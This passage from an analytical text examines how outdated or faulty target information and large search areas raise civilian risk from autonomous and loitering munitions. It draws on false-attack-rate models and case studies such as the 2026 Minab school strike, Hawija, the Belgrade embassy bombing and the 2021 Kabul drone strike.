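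Such a restriction works well for a bomb that arrives within minutes of its release. A loitering munition launched at four in the morning with four hours of fuel could still be searching long after the night has ended. To comply, the unit that launched it would have to recall it or make it shut down before daybreak, and would have to know what time counts as daybreak.

The default boundary between day and night is crude. If a command has no better information, it counts day as running from the start of nautical twilight in the morning to its end in the evening, both of which occur when the sun is 12 degrees below the horizon. In Kyiv, evening nautical twilight ends at about 5:15 p.m. in late December and about 11 p.m. in late June. So 5:30 p.m. in late December counts as night, although many offices are still open, and 10 p.m. in late June counts as day, although most families are probably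 at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let commands replace the default with local knowledge and mention evening as a separate period, but their table has columns only for day, night and special events.

Special events need separate attention because they don't happen every day. The Joint Chiefs ask for particular care with religious holidays and local customs. Funerals are another example, since a cemetery can be empty for days and then hold a hundred mourners for an hour. Three days of observation without a funeral, however accurate, are a poor basis for estimating how many people will be there on the fourth. The Joint Chiefs want analysts to record their pattern-of-life data whenever they estimate that a strike on a cemetery would cause no casualties.

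An estimate based on pattern of life assumes that people's routines continue. A curfew, a power cut or the closure of a factory can change those routines overnight, and the recorded pattern is then out of date. Weeks of careful observation don't prevent this, and they can make the problem worse if staff trust the record too much because it is long.

### Displacement and return

War also changes where people live. When fighting approaches, families leave some buildings and crowd into others, so a city's population can stay roughly the same while the estimates for individual buildings become badly wrong. The population table is especially prone to this error because it assigns people to buildings by function. A school normally has many people by day and hardly any at night. If 300 displaced people sleep in a school of 20,000 square feet, it has 15 people per 1,000 square feet at night, when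 the table may give a figure close to zero. An analyst who relied on the table could recommend attacking the school at night, when it is fullest.

The US method accounts for some signs of displacement. Refugee camps are among the most sensitive entries on the no-strike list, and analysts must consider any tents they see in the target area. If they can't tell how people use the tents, they apply the population density for poor rural housing. This helps when displaced people live in tents, which show up in aerial images, but not when they sleep in the school, because its roof looks the same whether or not anyone is inside.

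Aid organisations often know where civilians are staying before armed forces do. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to encourage these organisations to report the precise boundaries of their sites and how long they expected to occupy them, which gives each entry on the no-strike list an expiry date. Commands may also list a place that is at risk before anyone has verified it. But a family that moves into an empty warehouse usually has no organisation to report its location.

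An evacuation creates the opposite problem when it ends. Suppose the residents of a district have fled, and after the shelling stops, 5% of those still away come home each day. After a week 30% of the residents are back, after two weeks 51%, and after 90 days 99%. The 2009 standard allowed 180 days only if nothing suggested a change. Unless someone noticed the returns, an image from the day the shelling stopped would still have met the standard on the ninetieth day, when the district was almost fully inhabited. Real returns may be much less regular. Thousands of people may wait for months and then go home within days of a ceasefire.

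An estimate that an evacuated district is empty can be wrong even at the height of the evacuation, because some people are too old, ill or poor to leave, or refuse to. Those who stay are still civilians, and if 2% of 10,000 residents stay, there are 200 of them. They may also be harder to observe than the population was before, since people sheltering in cellars create little of the traffic and activity that analysts use to work out a pattern of life.

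Buildings can return to civilian use too. When an enemy uses a protected building for military purposes, the command may record it as a lawful target, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend reviewing it periodically from then on. If the building shows no sign of returning to its original function after 12 months, the command should work with analysts to remove the civilian entry from the database. This rule is sensible if staff have been observing the building. Otherwise, they may have seen no civilian use only because they weren't looking, and patients could be back in a clinic that the database lists solely as a target.

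### Weapons that respond to movement

The calculation for the track assumed that the timing of the strike is independent of who is passing. That is reasonable for a bomb that hits fixed coordinates at a planned time, but doubtful for an autonomous weapon whose sensors respond to heat, movement or weight. Such a weapon strikes when something moves past, and civilians are often moving at the same time.

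Suppose that military lorries use a road at a rate of one an hour during 12 quiet hours and five an hour during 12 busy hours. Civilians enter the danger zone twice an hour in the quiet period and 20 times an hour in the busy one, and each stays for three minutes. At least one civilian is in the zone 9.5% of the time in the quiet hours, 63% of the time in the busy hours, and 36% of the time over the whole day. But five out of every six lorries come during the busy hours, so if the weapon is equally likely to strike any of the lorries, the chance that a civilian is in the zone during the strike is 54%. An analyst who watched the road all day and reported 36% would have the correct average for the day but would underestimate the risk of the strike by a third.

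The difference is greater if civilian vehicles also match the target profile. A passing civilian then triggers the strike, as with a mine, so a civilian is certain to be in the danger zone when it happens. The relevant figure for such a weapon on the quiet track is the 86% chance that someone enters within the hour, provided that the sensor reacts to everyone who does.

Movement can also make civilians less likely to be present. During a strict curfew nearly all the traffic may be military, and drivers who see an armoured column coming may turn off the road. A first strike may also clear the road, or it may draw people in to help the wounded. In all these cases the average for the whole day is a poor estimate. Staff can get a better one from their recordings of the road by counting the civilians in the danger zone only when a vehicle that fits the target profile is passing.

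## Why does a larger search area weaken the judgment?

Recordings of one road are a good guide to a strike on that road. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres may strike on any of dozens of roads, and staff will probably have watched only a few of them. For the others, the commander has to rely on what such roads are usually like.

### Judging a class of objects

The commander judges a class of objects, not a chosen target, as in the earlier example of the searching drone. Heather Roff, who researches these weapons, made the same point at an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). The size of the area matters because the commander also has to judge how many lawful targets and how many look-alikes there are per square kilometre.

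Each extra square kilometre adds objects that nobody has checked. Suppose that one enemy troop carrier in ten stands beside an occupied house, where a strike would do excessive harm. If the search area holds one carrier, there is a 90% chance that striking it would be acceptable. If the area holds ten, the chance that all ten would be acceptable targets is only 35%. The ICRC requires the user's judgment to hold for every strike the weapon might make, and this requirement is therefore much harder to meet in the larger area. But a larger area doesn't always make a single strike riskier. If the weapon can strike only once, and is equally likely to strike any of the carriers, the chance of excessive harm is 10% in both cases.

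A larger area also tends to include more kinds of place. Five square kilometres may be all farmland, while a hundred may include villages, a market and a motorway junction. Staff who count the vehicles on the farmland and multiply by twenty could badly misjudge the number in the whole area, even if they counted carefully.

New objects also enter the search area across its edge. A square of 1 square kilometre has 4 km of edge and a square of 100 square kilometres has 40 km, so with similar traffic about ten times as many vehicles enter the larger one each hour. These newcomers are a smaller share of the vehicles inside it, however, because it covers a hundred times as much ground. A strip 100 km long and 1 km wide has the same area as the larger square but 202 km of edge, so about five times as many vehicles would enter it.

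Unless surveillance grows with the search area, the information about each part of the area also gets older. A reconnaissance drone that covers 100 square kilometres an hour can survey a 50-square-kilometre district every half hour, so its latest observation of a given spot is 15 minutes old on average. In an area of 400 square kilometres, a full round takes four hours and the average age is two hours. If the facts at each spot change once every five hours on average, 95% of the latest observations are still correct at any moment in the district, compared with 69% in the larger area.

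### The false attack rate

Wide-area search munitions fly over an area and attack what they recognise as targets. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) calculates the false target attack rate, written here as *b*, by multiplying the number of look-alikes per square kilometre by the chance that the weapon attacks a look-alike it encounters. This rate is the number of false attacks to expect per square kilometre searched.

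The chance of a false attack builds up over an area *A* in the same way as the chance of a change builds up over time for a fact that changes at a constant rate:

chance of at least one false attack = 1 − exp(−*bA*)

If there are 0.5 look-alikes per square kilometre and the weapon misreads 1% of them, *b* is 0.005. The chance of at least one false attack is then 5% over 10 square kilometres and 39% over 100.

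Those figures apply to a weapon that can go on striking. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes the extreme case, in which a faulty weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets over a wide area until it runs out of ammunition. A loitering munition with one warhead can make only one mistake, and it may find a real target before it makes it. Let *a* be the number of real targets per square kilometre that the weapon would recognise and attack. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derive a result equivalent to

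chance of a false attack = *b*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − exp(−(*a* + *b*)*A*))

When *a* = 0.01, meaning one such target per 100 square kilometres, a search of 100 square kilometres ends in a false attack 26% of the time and an attack on a real target 52% of the time. In the remaining 22%, the weapon finds nothing to attack.

The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the area contains exactly one real target at a random location and the weapon always recognises it. The false attack rate is 0.005 throughout.

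| Area searched | Weapon that can keep striking: at least one false attack | One warhead, real targets throughout the area: false attack | One warhead, a single real target: false attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 100 km² | 39% | 26% | 21% |
| 1,000 km² | 99% | 33% | 80% |

When real targets are as common in the added ground as in the original area, the chance of a false attack levels off at *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is one third here. One third of all strikes are also false, whatever the size of the area. Enlarging the area in this case makes a strike more likely but doesn't make a given strike more likely to be wrong, which is an exception to the usual view that a larger area undermines the judgment.

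The exception does not apply when the commander is looking for one particular target. Enlarging the search area then adds look-alikes but no targets, and the proportion of false strikes rises from 2% to 80%. Something similar happens whenever the enemy's vehicles are concentrated in one part of the search area.

Kish and colleagues also consider a target whose position is roughly known. In their example, the search radius is ten times the standard deviation of the error in the reported position. The target then has a 99% chance of being in the innermost 9% of the area. The other 91% contains nine tenths of the look-alikes but almost certainly not the target. If the munition has to search the whole circle at one sensor setting, and the mission planner allows at most a 20% chance of a false attack, its chance of attacking the real target is less than 6%. That chance is much higher if the munition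 can become stricter about what it attacks as it spirals outwards, and eventually stop attacking. For a target with a roughly known position, a smaller search area can therefore protect civilians with little loss of military effectiveness.

### Where the numbers come from

A manufacturer can supply the 1% chance of misreading a look-alike, but only somebody who knows the area can supply the density of 0.5 look-alikes per square kilometre. Jacques says that engineers can estimate the misreading rate by carrying the sensor on test flights, but that the density must be varied to suit the terrain. The false attack rate for a weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert, for example, will be much lower than for one looking for a command van around a motorway junction. An error in the density matters more in a large search. If there are twice as many look-alikes as the staff believe,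 the risk over 10 square kilometres is 10% instead of 5%, and over 100 square kilometres it is 63% instead of 39%.

The 1% figure is also far too low for some look-alikes. A civilian lorry of the same model as the ones the army has requisitioned matches the target profile exactly, so a weapon that works perfectly will attack it nearly every time. With 0.5 such lorries per square kilometre, a weapon that searches one square kilometre has a 39% chance of making a false attack.

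Better recognition can make up for a larger search area when the sensor can tell targets from civilian objects, but not when, for example, a civilian lorry is identical to a military one. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says it is already feasible to train an algorithm on a very good set of images of, say, Russian tanks and send a loitering munition to an area to look for them. If such training cut misreadings from 1% to 0.1%, the weapon could search ten times the area at the same risk.

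A stricter sensor also misses more real targets. In another example from Kish and colleagues, a munition looks for one target in an area where it would meet 25 look-alikes on average. At the setting most likely to succeed, it has a 54% chance of attacking the target and a 32% chance of attacking a look-alike. Limiting the chance of a false attack to 20% requires a stricter setting, which roughly halves the misreading rate but lowers the chance of attacking the target to 48%. That reduction is modest, but the example assumes a very capable sensor.

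Designers have a military reason to avoid false attacks, because a munition that hits the wrong vehicle can no longer hit the right one. Jacques reports that earlier analyses found that the false attack rate was the most critical factor in these weapons' success. The rate matters less to success when the area contains many real targets, because the munition will often find a real target before it attacks a false one. A weapon can therefore succeed militarily with a false attack rate that is still unacceptable for civilians.

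Both sets of calculations assume that look-alikes are scattered at random and, for the most part, that misreadings are independent, but real errors tend to repeat. Jacques gives an example with three types of look-alike, which the weapon misreads 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, or 10% on average across the mix. If one munition has misread an object, a second will misread it 14.5% of the time, because the object is probably one of the more confusing ones. Requiring a second munition to confirm each target would then reduce false attacks from 10% of look-alikes to 1.45%, rather than the 1% expected if errors were independent. This is still a large improvement, but it would be smaller if both munitions had the same blind spot, such as a particular angle of view.

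### How flying time becomes area

As in the search for the vehicle that left the crossroads,

area searched = speed × sensor width × time

A drone that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 1 km wide searches 100 square kilometres in an hour. At a rate of 0.005 false attacks per square kilometre, it would make an average of 0.5 false attacks per hour. If it can keep striking, the risk of at least one false attack is 39% after one hour and 86% after four. A missile that flies at 900 km/h with the same sensor covers 100 square kilometres in less than seven minutes. A one-hour limit would therefore let the missile search nine times as much area as the drone.

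A weapon can fly over the same ground repeatedly, so the total area it searches can be larger than the district it is confined to. The loitering munition in the earlier example had four hours of fuel and a district of 50 square kilometres. At 100 km/h, with a 1 km strip, it covers the district in half an hour and can do so eight times. If the same vehicles stay parked there and the sensor classifies each one the same way every time, the chance of a false attack is no more than for one pass, 22%. If it finds different vehicles on every pass, the chance is the same as for 400 square kilometres of new ground, 86%. The real figure is probably in between, since some vehicles move and a sensor may misidentify a vehicle from one direction after identifying it correctly from another. A boundary around the district therefore limits where a false attack can happen, but the chance of one can still rise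 with repeated passes.

Look-alikes can also come to a weapon that doesn't move. The US Navy's CAPTOR, now retired, was a mine moored to the seabed that released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. Its published range was 8,000 yards (7.3 km), which covers a circle of about 168 square kilometres. The circle never grew, but every vessel that entered it was another that the mine could wrongly attack. The number of look-alikes that come within a stationary weapon's range depends on the traffic and on how long the weapon stays active.

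### Minutes and hours over enemy radars

Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. HARM, an American missile, flies at more than 1,200 km/h and has a range of over 90 km, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. It can't circle and wait, so it is only useful if a pilot fires it at a particular radar. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that can stay up for more than two and a half hours and fly up to 500 km. Its user can launch it without knowing of any particular radar, and nobody approves the target it finds. Both weapons attack the same kind of target, so the main difference is how long and how far each can search.

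Published figures for the Harpy's endurance vary. StrategyPage's *Fatal Patience* (2016) gives six hours for the existing model and nine for the Harpy NG. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and mentions "extended loitering capability" but gives no number of hours. Depending on the figure, the Harpy can search for between 33 and 120 times as long as a HARM is in flight. The 500 km is a distance, and the area searched depends on how wide a strip the sensor covers. A camera that sees a 1 km strip would cover 500 square kilometres, but a sensor that detects radar signals can probably cover a much wider strip.

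Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* points out that a longer flight lets the weapon look for unknown air-defence sites as well as known ones. However, the user also knows less about where the strike will happen. Shelby Smith, whom Jensen quotes, suggests that the limits on such munitions' range could be a model for keeping some control without human monitoring.

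The Harpy's large search area matters less than it would for a weapon that attacks lorries, because few civilian objects resemble an air-defence radar. If there were one similar civilian radar per 10,000 square kilometres, and the weapon mistook 1% of them for air-defence radars, searching that whole area would carry a 1% chance of a false attack. With the look-alike vehicles in the earlier example, the risk reaches 1% after two square kilometres.

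A radar signal can help a weapon avoid striking the wrong object, but it doesn't show whether the radar is on a bare hill or beside a block of flats. A pilot who fires a HARM at a known radar can have someone check that radar's surroundings beforehand. The user of a Harpy would have to check around every place in the search area where a radar might be operating, and a larger area contains more such places.

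Some weapons find their own targets in a very small area. *Army of None* describes the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that scatters 40 small munitions over several acres, each of which looks for a vehicle beneath it for a few seconds. Over five acres, or about 0.02 square kilometres, a false attack rate of 0.005 per square kilometre gives about a 0.01% chance of a false attack. The weapon can destroy a whole column of tanks, but the commander must already know that the tanks are there to make use of it. The commander could still be wrong, and if the column consists of buses, the small search area does not protect them.

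### Ships that have moved since the launch

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile was in service with the US Navy from 1982 to 1994. A ship or submarine fired it over the horizon towards the possible position of a Soviet ship. When it arrived, the missile flew a search pattern, looking for the radar signatures of Soviet ships, and attacked if it found one. The Navy never fired it in combat.

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on the missile, told Scharre that crews distrusted it and called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". It could fly further than the launching ship could see, so the first report of the target had to come from something like a helicopter or patrol aircraft. Unless that aircraft kept watching, the area where the target might be kept growing while the missile was in flight. The missile could search more widely to compensate, but it couldn't reliably tell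 a warship from a merchant ship, and a wider search made it more likely to come across a merchant ship. The Navy might have accepted that risk in an all-out war, but in anything less, commanders were unlikely to get permission to fire.

The risk of hitting the wrong ship rises quickly as the search area grows. Suppose a missile takes half an hour to arrive and the target warship can do 30 knots. The warship could then be anywhere in a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. If there is one merchant ship per 1,000 square kilometres and, as a worst case, the missile attacks the first ship it meets, it hits a merchant ship 62% of the time. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the circle covers 9,700 square kilometres and the missile hits a merchant ship 90% of the time.

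McGrath also worried about wasting missiles. They are expensive and a ship carries few of them, so a commander wants good evidence of a target before firing one. McGrath chose a data link over more autonomy when asked what a future missile most needed. In the same example, an update on the warship's position five minutes before the missile arrives would shrink the circle to 67 square kilometres and the chance of hitting a merchant ship to about 3%. The missile's seeker and flight time would be the same, but it would have a smaller area to search because its information would be newer.

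The US Navy's new anti-ship Tomahawk has a data link of this kind, according to Army Recognition's *US Navy's USS Spruance destroyer fires new Maritime Strike Tomahawk missile*. The Navy may already have used the missile in combat. Sauer and Fabey (2026), in *US forces employ suspected new variant of Tomahawk cruise missile*, tentatively identify it in an official photograph from that year's American operation against Iran. CIMSEC (2024), a forum on naval strategy, sees more promise in the search itself and argues that missiles able to scout for themselves will let fleets fire on less information and fight at a faster tempo. That would help against an enemy who jams data links, but it brings back the risk to merchant ships unless the missiles are much better at telling ships apart than the old Tomahawk was.

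### Open sea and a city block

Article 36's claim that a larger area means less control applies when the areas being compared are equally complex. Richard Moyes told the ICRC's 2016 meeting that a large area at sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land, but he gave no measured densities.

A weapon searching 100 square kilometres of open sea, with one merchant ship per 1,000 square kilometres, can expect to meet 0.1 look-alikes. A weapon searching a city block 100 metres square, with 50 parked vehicles, can expect to meet 50. If each weapon misreads 1% of the look-alikes it meets, the chance of at least one false attack is 0.1% at sea and 39% in the block, although the block is one ten-thousandth of the size. The block is as risky as 100 square kilometres of countryside with 0.5 look-alikes per square kilometre, because both areas contain 50 look-alikes.

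The target's surroundings also differ. On the open sea, the explosion usually endangers only the people on board, whereas a correct strike on a military lorry in the city block could kill people in the flats above it. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) links this difference to how armed forces use loitering munitions. On land, the time and place of a strike are uncertain and there are many civilians and many kinds of object, so many of these weapons reportedly need an operator to approve each strike.

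Approval of a strike matters because loitering munitions can reach large areas. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, found that current models designed for use against people can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. A 5 km radius covers about 79 square kilometres, and a 50 km radius covers about 7,900. Manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 loitering munitions in the study for use in populated areas. Most manufacturers say that a person must authorise the strike, but some also hint that their weapons could attack without that authorisation.

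The sea can contain civilian objects too. When one participant at the ICRC's meeting suggested that autonomy would be easier at sea because there is less clutter, another replied that this was less and less true, since the number of civilian objects there, including scientific and industrial vehicles, was increasing. Ships also keep to lanes and gather near ports, so the average density of ships across an ocean would understate the density in a busy strait. Scharre's 2016 example of a probably lawful use is limited to an attack on military vehicles where there are no civilians, such as underwater, with a weapon whose operation is sufficiently restricted in time and space.

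A city block is easier to watch because a single drone can keep most of it in view. Somebody could check the 50 vehicles one by one, exclude the civilian ones and notice when another drives in. The commander would then be judging particular vehicles again rather than a density. If the 50 vehicles were spread over 100 square kilometres, a drone that covers 100 square kilometres an hour would need an hour to see them all, and the first ones it saw might have left by then.

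## What do strikes based on old or faulty information show?

Target information can go out of date even for buildings, which should be the easiest targets to keep current because they don't move and staff can check them years before a war begins. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and the American target database apparently still listed it as military.

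The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is publicly known about how the mistake happened comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Several news outlets may have relied on the same few officials. The building's history is much better documented, because satellite images show it year by year.

### A school beside its former base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016, separating the school from the base. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015, the separate entrances to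 between mid-2015 and early 2016, and the first visible play area to 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that satellite images showed brightly coloured walls as early as 2018, and that the same walls appeared in photographs on the school's website.

The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes how staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 and started calling parents to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. Many parents told reporters that the explosion came half an hour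 or less after the first call. An hour later the school might have been nearly empty, but it would still have been a civilian object and striking it would still have been a mistake.

Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, collected accounts from survivors and rescuers. A teacher said less than a minute separated the first two missiles. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved pupils to the prayer room after the first, and that the second hit that area. Both accounts can be true only if staff moved the pupils very quickly, but in both, a second missile struck people who had survived the first.

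Counts of the dead differ. The Iranian Red Crescent gave 175, according to Reuters. State media soon settled on 168, which the Associated Press reports as the total. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, gives 168 as the number of children alone, plus 14 adults. One of these versions is probably a misreading of the other. In April the Minab prosecutor reduced the official total from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its figure is the best supported because it doesn't depend on an official count, although an older passage in the same record still gives 152 dead and 117 children.

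### A correct note outside the target database

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. According to The New York Times, the DIA's entry labelled the school building as military when the DIA passed it to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives the same account. It is less clear what the officers thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that the list described it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

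A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery hadn't become widely enough known among staffs and agencies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database entry.

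The 2019 note did not reduce the information age of the judgment behind the strike, because the people who made that judgment never saw the note. The reviews didn't reduce it either, because a reviewer who reads an old entry, finds nothing odd and passes it on has observed nothing new about the building. If a database records only the date of the last review, an entry based on ten-year-old information can look as if it is a month old.

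The images used were also seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. That is about 28 times the 90-day limit in the American rules of 2009, a limit the 2015 edition relaxed. But the images' age can't be the whole explanation, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the separate entrances and the coloured walls. Whoever relied on the images either didn't look for such changes or didn't understand what they meant. The belief that the building was military was older than the images, and had probably been wrong for about ten years when the missile struck.

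Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, partly excuses the reviewers because the new walls and entrance were subtle changes. Somebody looking at only one image would have had little reason to doubt the entry. That would explain why a reviewer might miss the changes, but not why nobody compared the images or searched for the school online, when even a scan of Iranian business listings turned it up.

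This evidence suggests that the judgment had once been correct but was now outdated. Former officials told Albergotti that the base had probably been on a target list Central Command had built over decades. However, planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and The Washington Post couldn't establish whether the school was among them. If planners added it then, their judgment was wrong from the start, perhaps because they relied on an old description of the base.

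### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

In July 2026 CNN reported that the target databases had displayed warnings about old information before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who said that the target-development platform repeatedly displayed alerts that fresh verification was needed. Senior commanders went ahead for "expediency", a decision that the sources said contributed directly to the strike on the school.

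*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report by 袁 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives a fuller version of the CNN account. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts were short of time, so they first updated the "high-level" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. Many "low-level" targets remained unchecked when the war began, and some of the information on them was ten years old. Both the old database, MIDB, and its intended successor, MARS, indicated that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it.

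Starting with the launchers made some sense, because their positions go out of date much faster than a building's function. But a slow rate of change is safe only if the information is fairly recent. Suppose that 1% of the military buildings on a target list change to civilian use each year. A list of 1,000 buildings would contain at most about ten that have changed if every entry is less than a year old, but about 95 if every entry is ten years old. Most of those wouldn't be schools, but an attacker with no newer information can't tell which ones are schools.

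On the same figures, a commander who looked into the warnings one at a time would find nothing wrong in nine cases out of ten, and could easily come to regard them as a formality. With a list this long, that would be a poor reason to ignore them. If an analyst needs an hour to compare an old image of a building with a new one, 25 analysts could check 1,000 buildings in a 40-hour week. A current image would have been enough in Minab, where one from December 2025 appeared, according to 袁, to show many people playing in the school yard.

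Twenty-five analysts may not have been available. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI for targeting, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for these posts. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Target vetting, a formal check of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine, and it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out for the school. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign.

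The no-strike list was a separate safeguard that might have caught the error even if the target database was wrong. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that everyone there knew the list was out of date. The office was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. It is unclear whether the update would have reached Minab in time, because nobody has said which sites it would have covered first.

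### An investigation that remains unpublished

In March, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that the United States had carried out the strike and hit the school through a targeting mistake. Other evidence supports American responsibility. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for The Washington Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Among the countries fighting, only the United States has Tomahawks. Israel denies any role. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

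The preliminary findings did not establish why nobody had double-checked the data. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, and Central Command has held it since. Cohen adds that the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week of the strike but never ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Three sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike, but a US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

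The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), so the claim that warnings were bypassed rests on a single news organisation's anonymous sources. It is the least certain part of the story, and the published accounts don't include how prominent the warnings were or which officers saw them. The evidence that the school was separate from the base doesn't depend on officials' statements.

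### The disputed role of AI

American forces planned the opening attacks with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that combines data from satellites, sensors and intelligence reports. It incorporated Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The Washington Post, Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. This led to early speculation that AI had picked the school.

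Most of the officials who have spoken about the cause disagree. Those who briefed The New York Times thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and described the strike as a common kind of human error. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare images and search public records faster than an analyst can. A former senior defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had spent decades preparing target lists for a war with Iran.

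Those arguments concern how the school got on to the list, but AI could still have contributed by speeding up the steps that followed. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and O'Connor reports a total of 13,000 after a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that people have very little time to review targets at that pace. O'Connor also mentions media reports that blame an over-reliance on AI. A link through the pace of the campaign is plausible but unproven, because no published account shows that a person would have checked this building if Maven had produced fewer suggestions.

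AI could also help with the checks. Some targeting experts want software that automatically compares target entries with public services such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. Such a tool would probably have raised an alarm about the school in Minab, which was highly visible online. It would be less likely to detect a family that has just moved into an empty warehouse. And an alarm only helps if commanders act on it, and they reportedly failed to act on the warnings they already had.

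### The neighbours in Hawija

The attackers in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq, were wrong about the target's surroundings rather than about the building itself, as the American military was in Minab. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija where the Islamic State group made car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and wrecked much of the district. In 2019 the Dutch defence ministry acknowledged about 70 deaths, including an unknown number of fighters. A later study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Utrecht University and the Iraqi organisation Al-Ghad counted at least 85 dead civilians.

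Displaced families had found shelter in the industrial area around the factory, a change that a standard population table doesn't show. In January 2025, a Dutch commission of inquiry led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager criticised the Dutch forces for relying heavily on American intelligence and for knowing too little about the people who lived near the factory.

At Hawija, planners missed nearby residents and also expected a far smaller explosion. These two errors multiply. For illustration, if an explosion reaches twice as far as expected, it covers four times the area, and if the population density is also ten times what planners expected, 40 times as many people are in danger. A fresh count of the residents would have revealed only part of the risk, because planners also needed to know roughly how much explosive was in the factory, which is hard to observe from the air at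 any time.

### The wrong address in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times attributes the error to outdated maps and poor intelligence work, and adds that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

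The bombing of the Chinese embassy involved two separate errors about location. The CIA had the wrong building from the start, as the arms agency's headquarters was a few hundred metres away. The military also checked the proposed target against databases of places it must not hit, but these still listed the embassy at the address across the river that it had left in 1996, so the check found no problem. A correct entry would have exposed the CIA's mistake. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered because staff were spread thin. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

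Adding more reviewers wouldn't necessarily have helped, because two reviewers who look up the embassy in the same outdated database will miss the same error, like two munitions with the same blind spot. Similarly, many officers shared responsibility for confirming the target at Minab, but apparently none consulted a source that would have contradicted the database.

### Eight hours of video in Kabul

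The strike on a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, was based on faulty information, and the age of that information played almost no part. Drone crews had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing an attack for the local branch of Islamic State. A Hellfire missile then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the supposed explosives in the car were containers of water.

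The crews' information about the car's location was only seconds old, but they had been wrong from the beginning about what its driver was doing. Their judgment was therefore mistaken rather than outdated. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed communication failures and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

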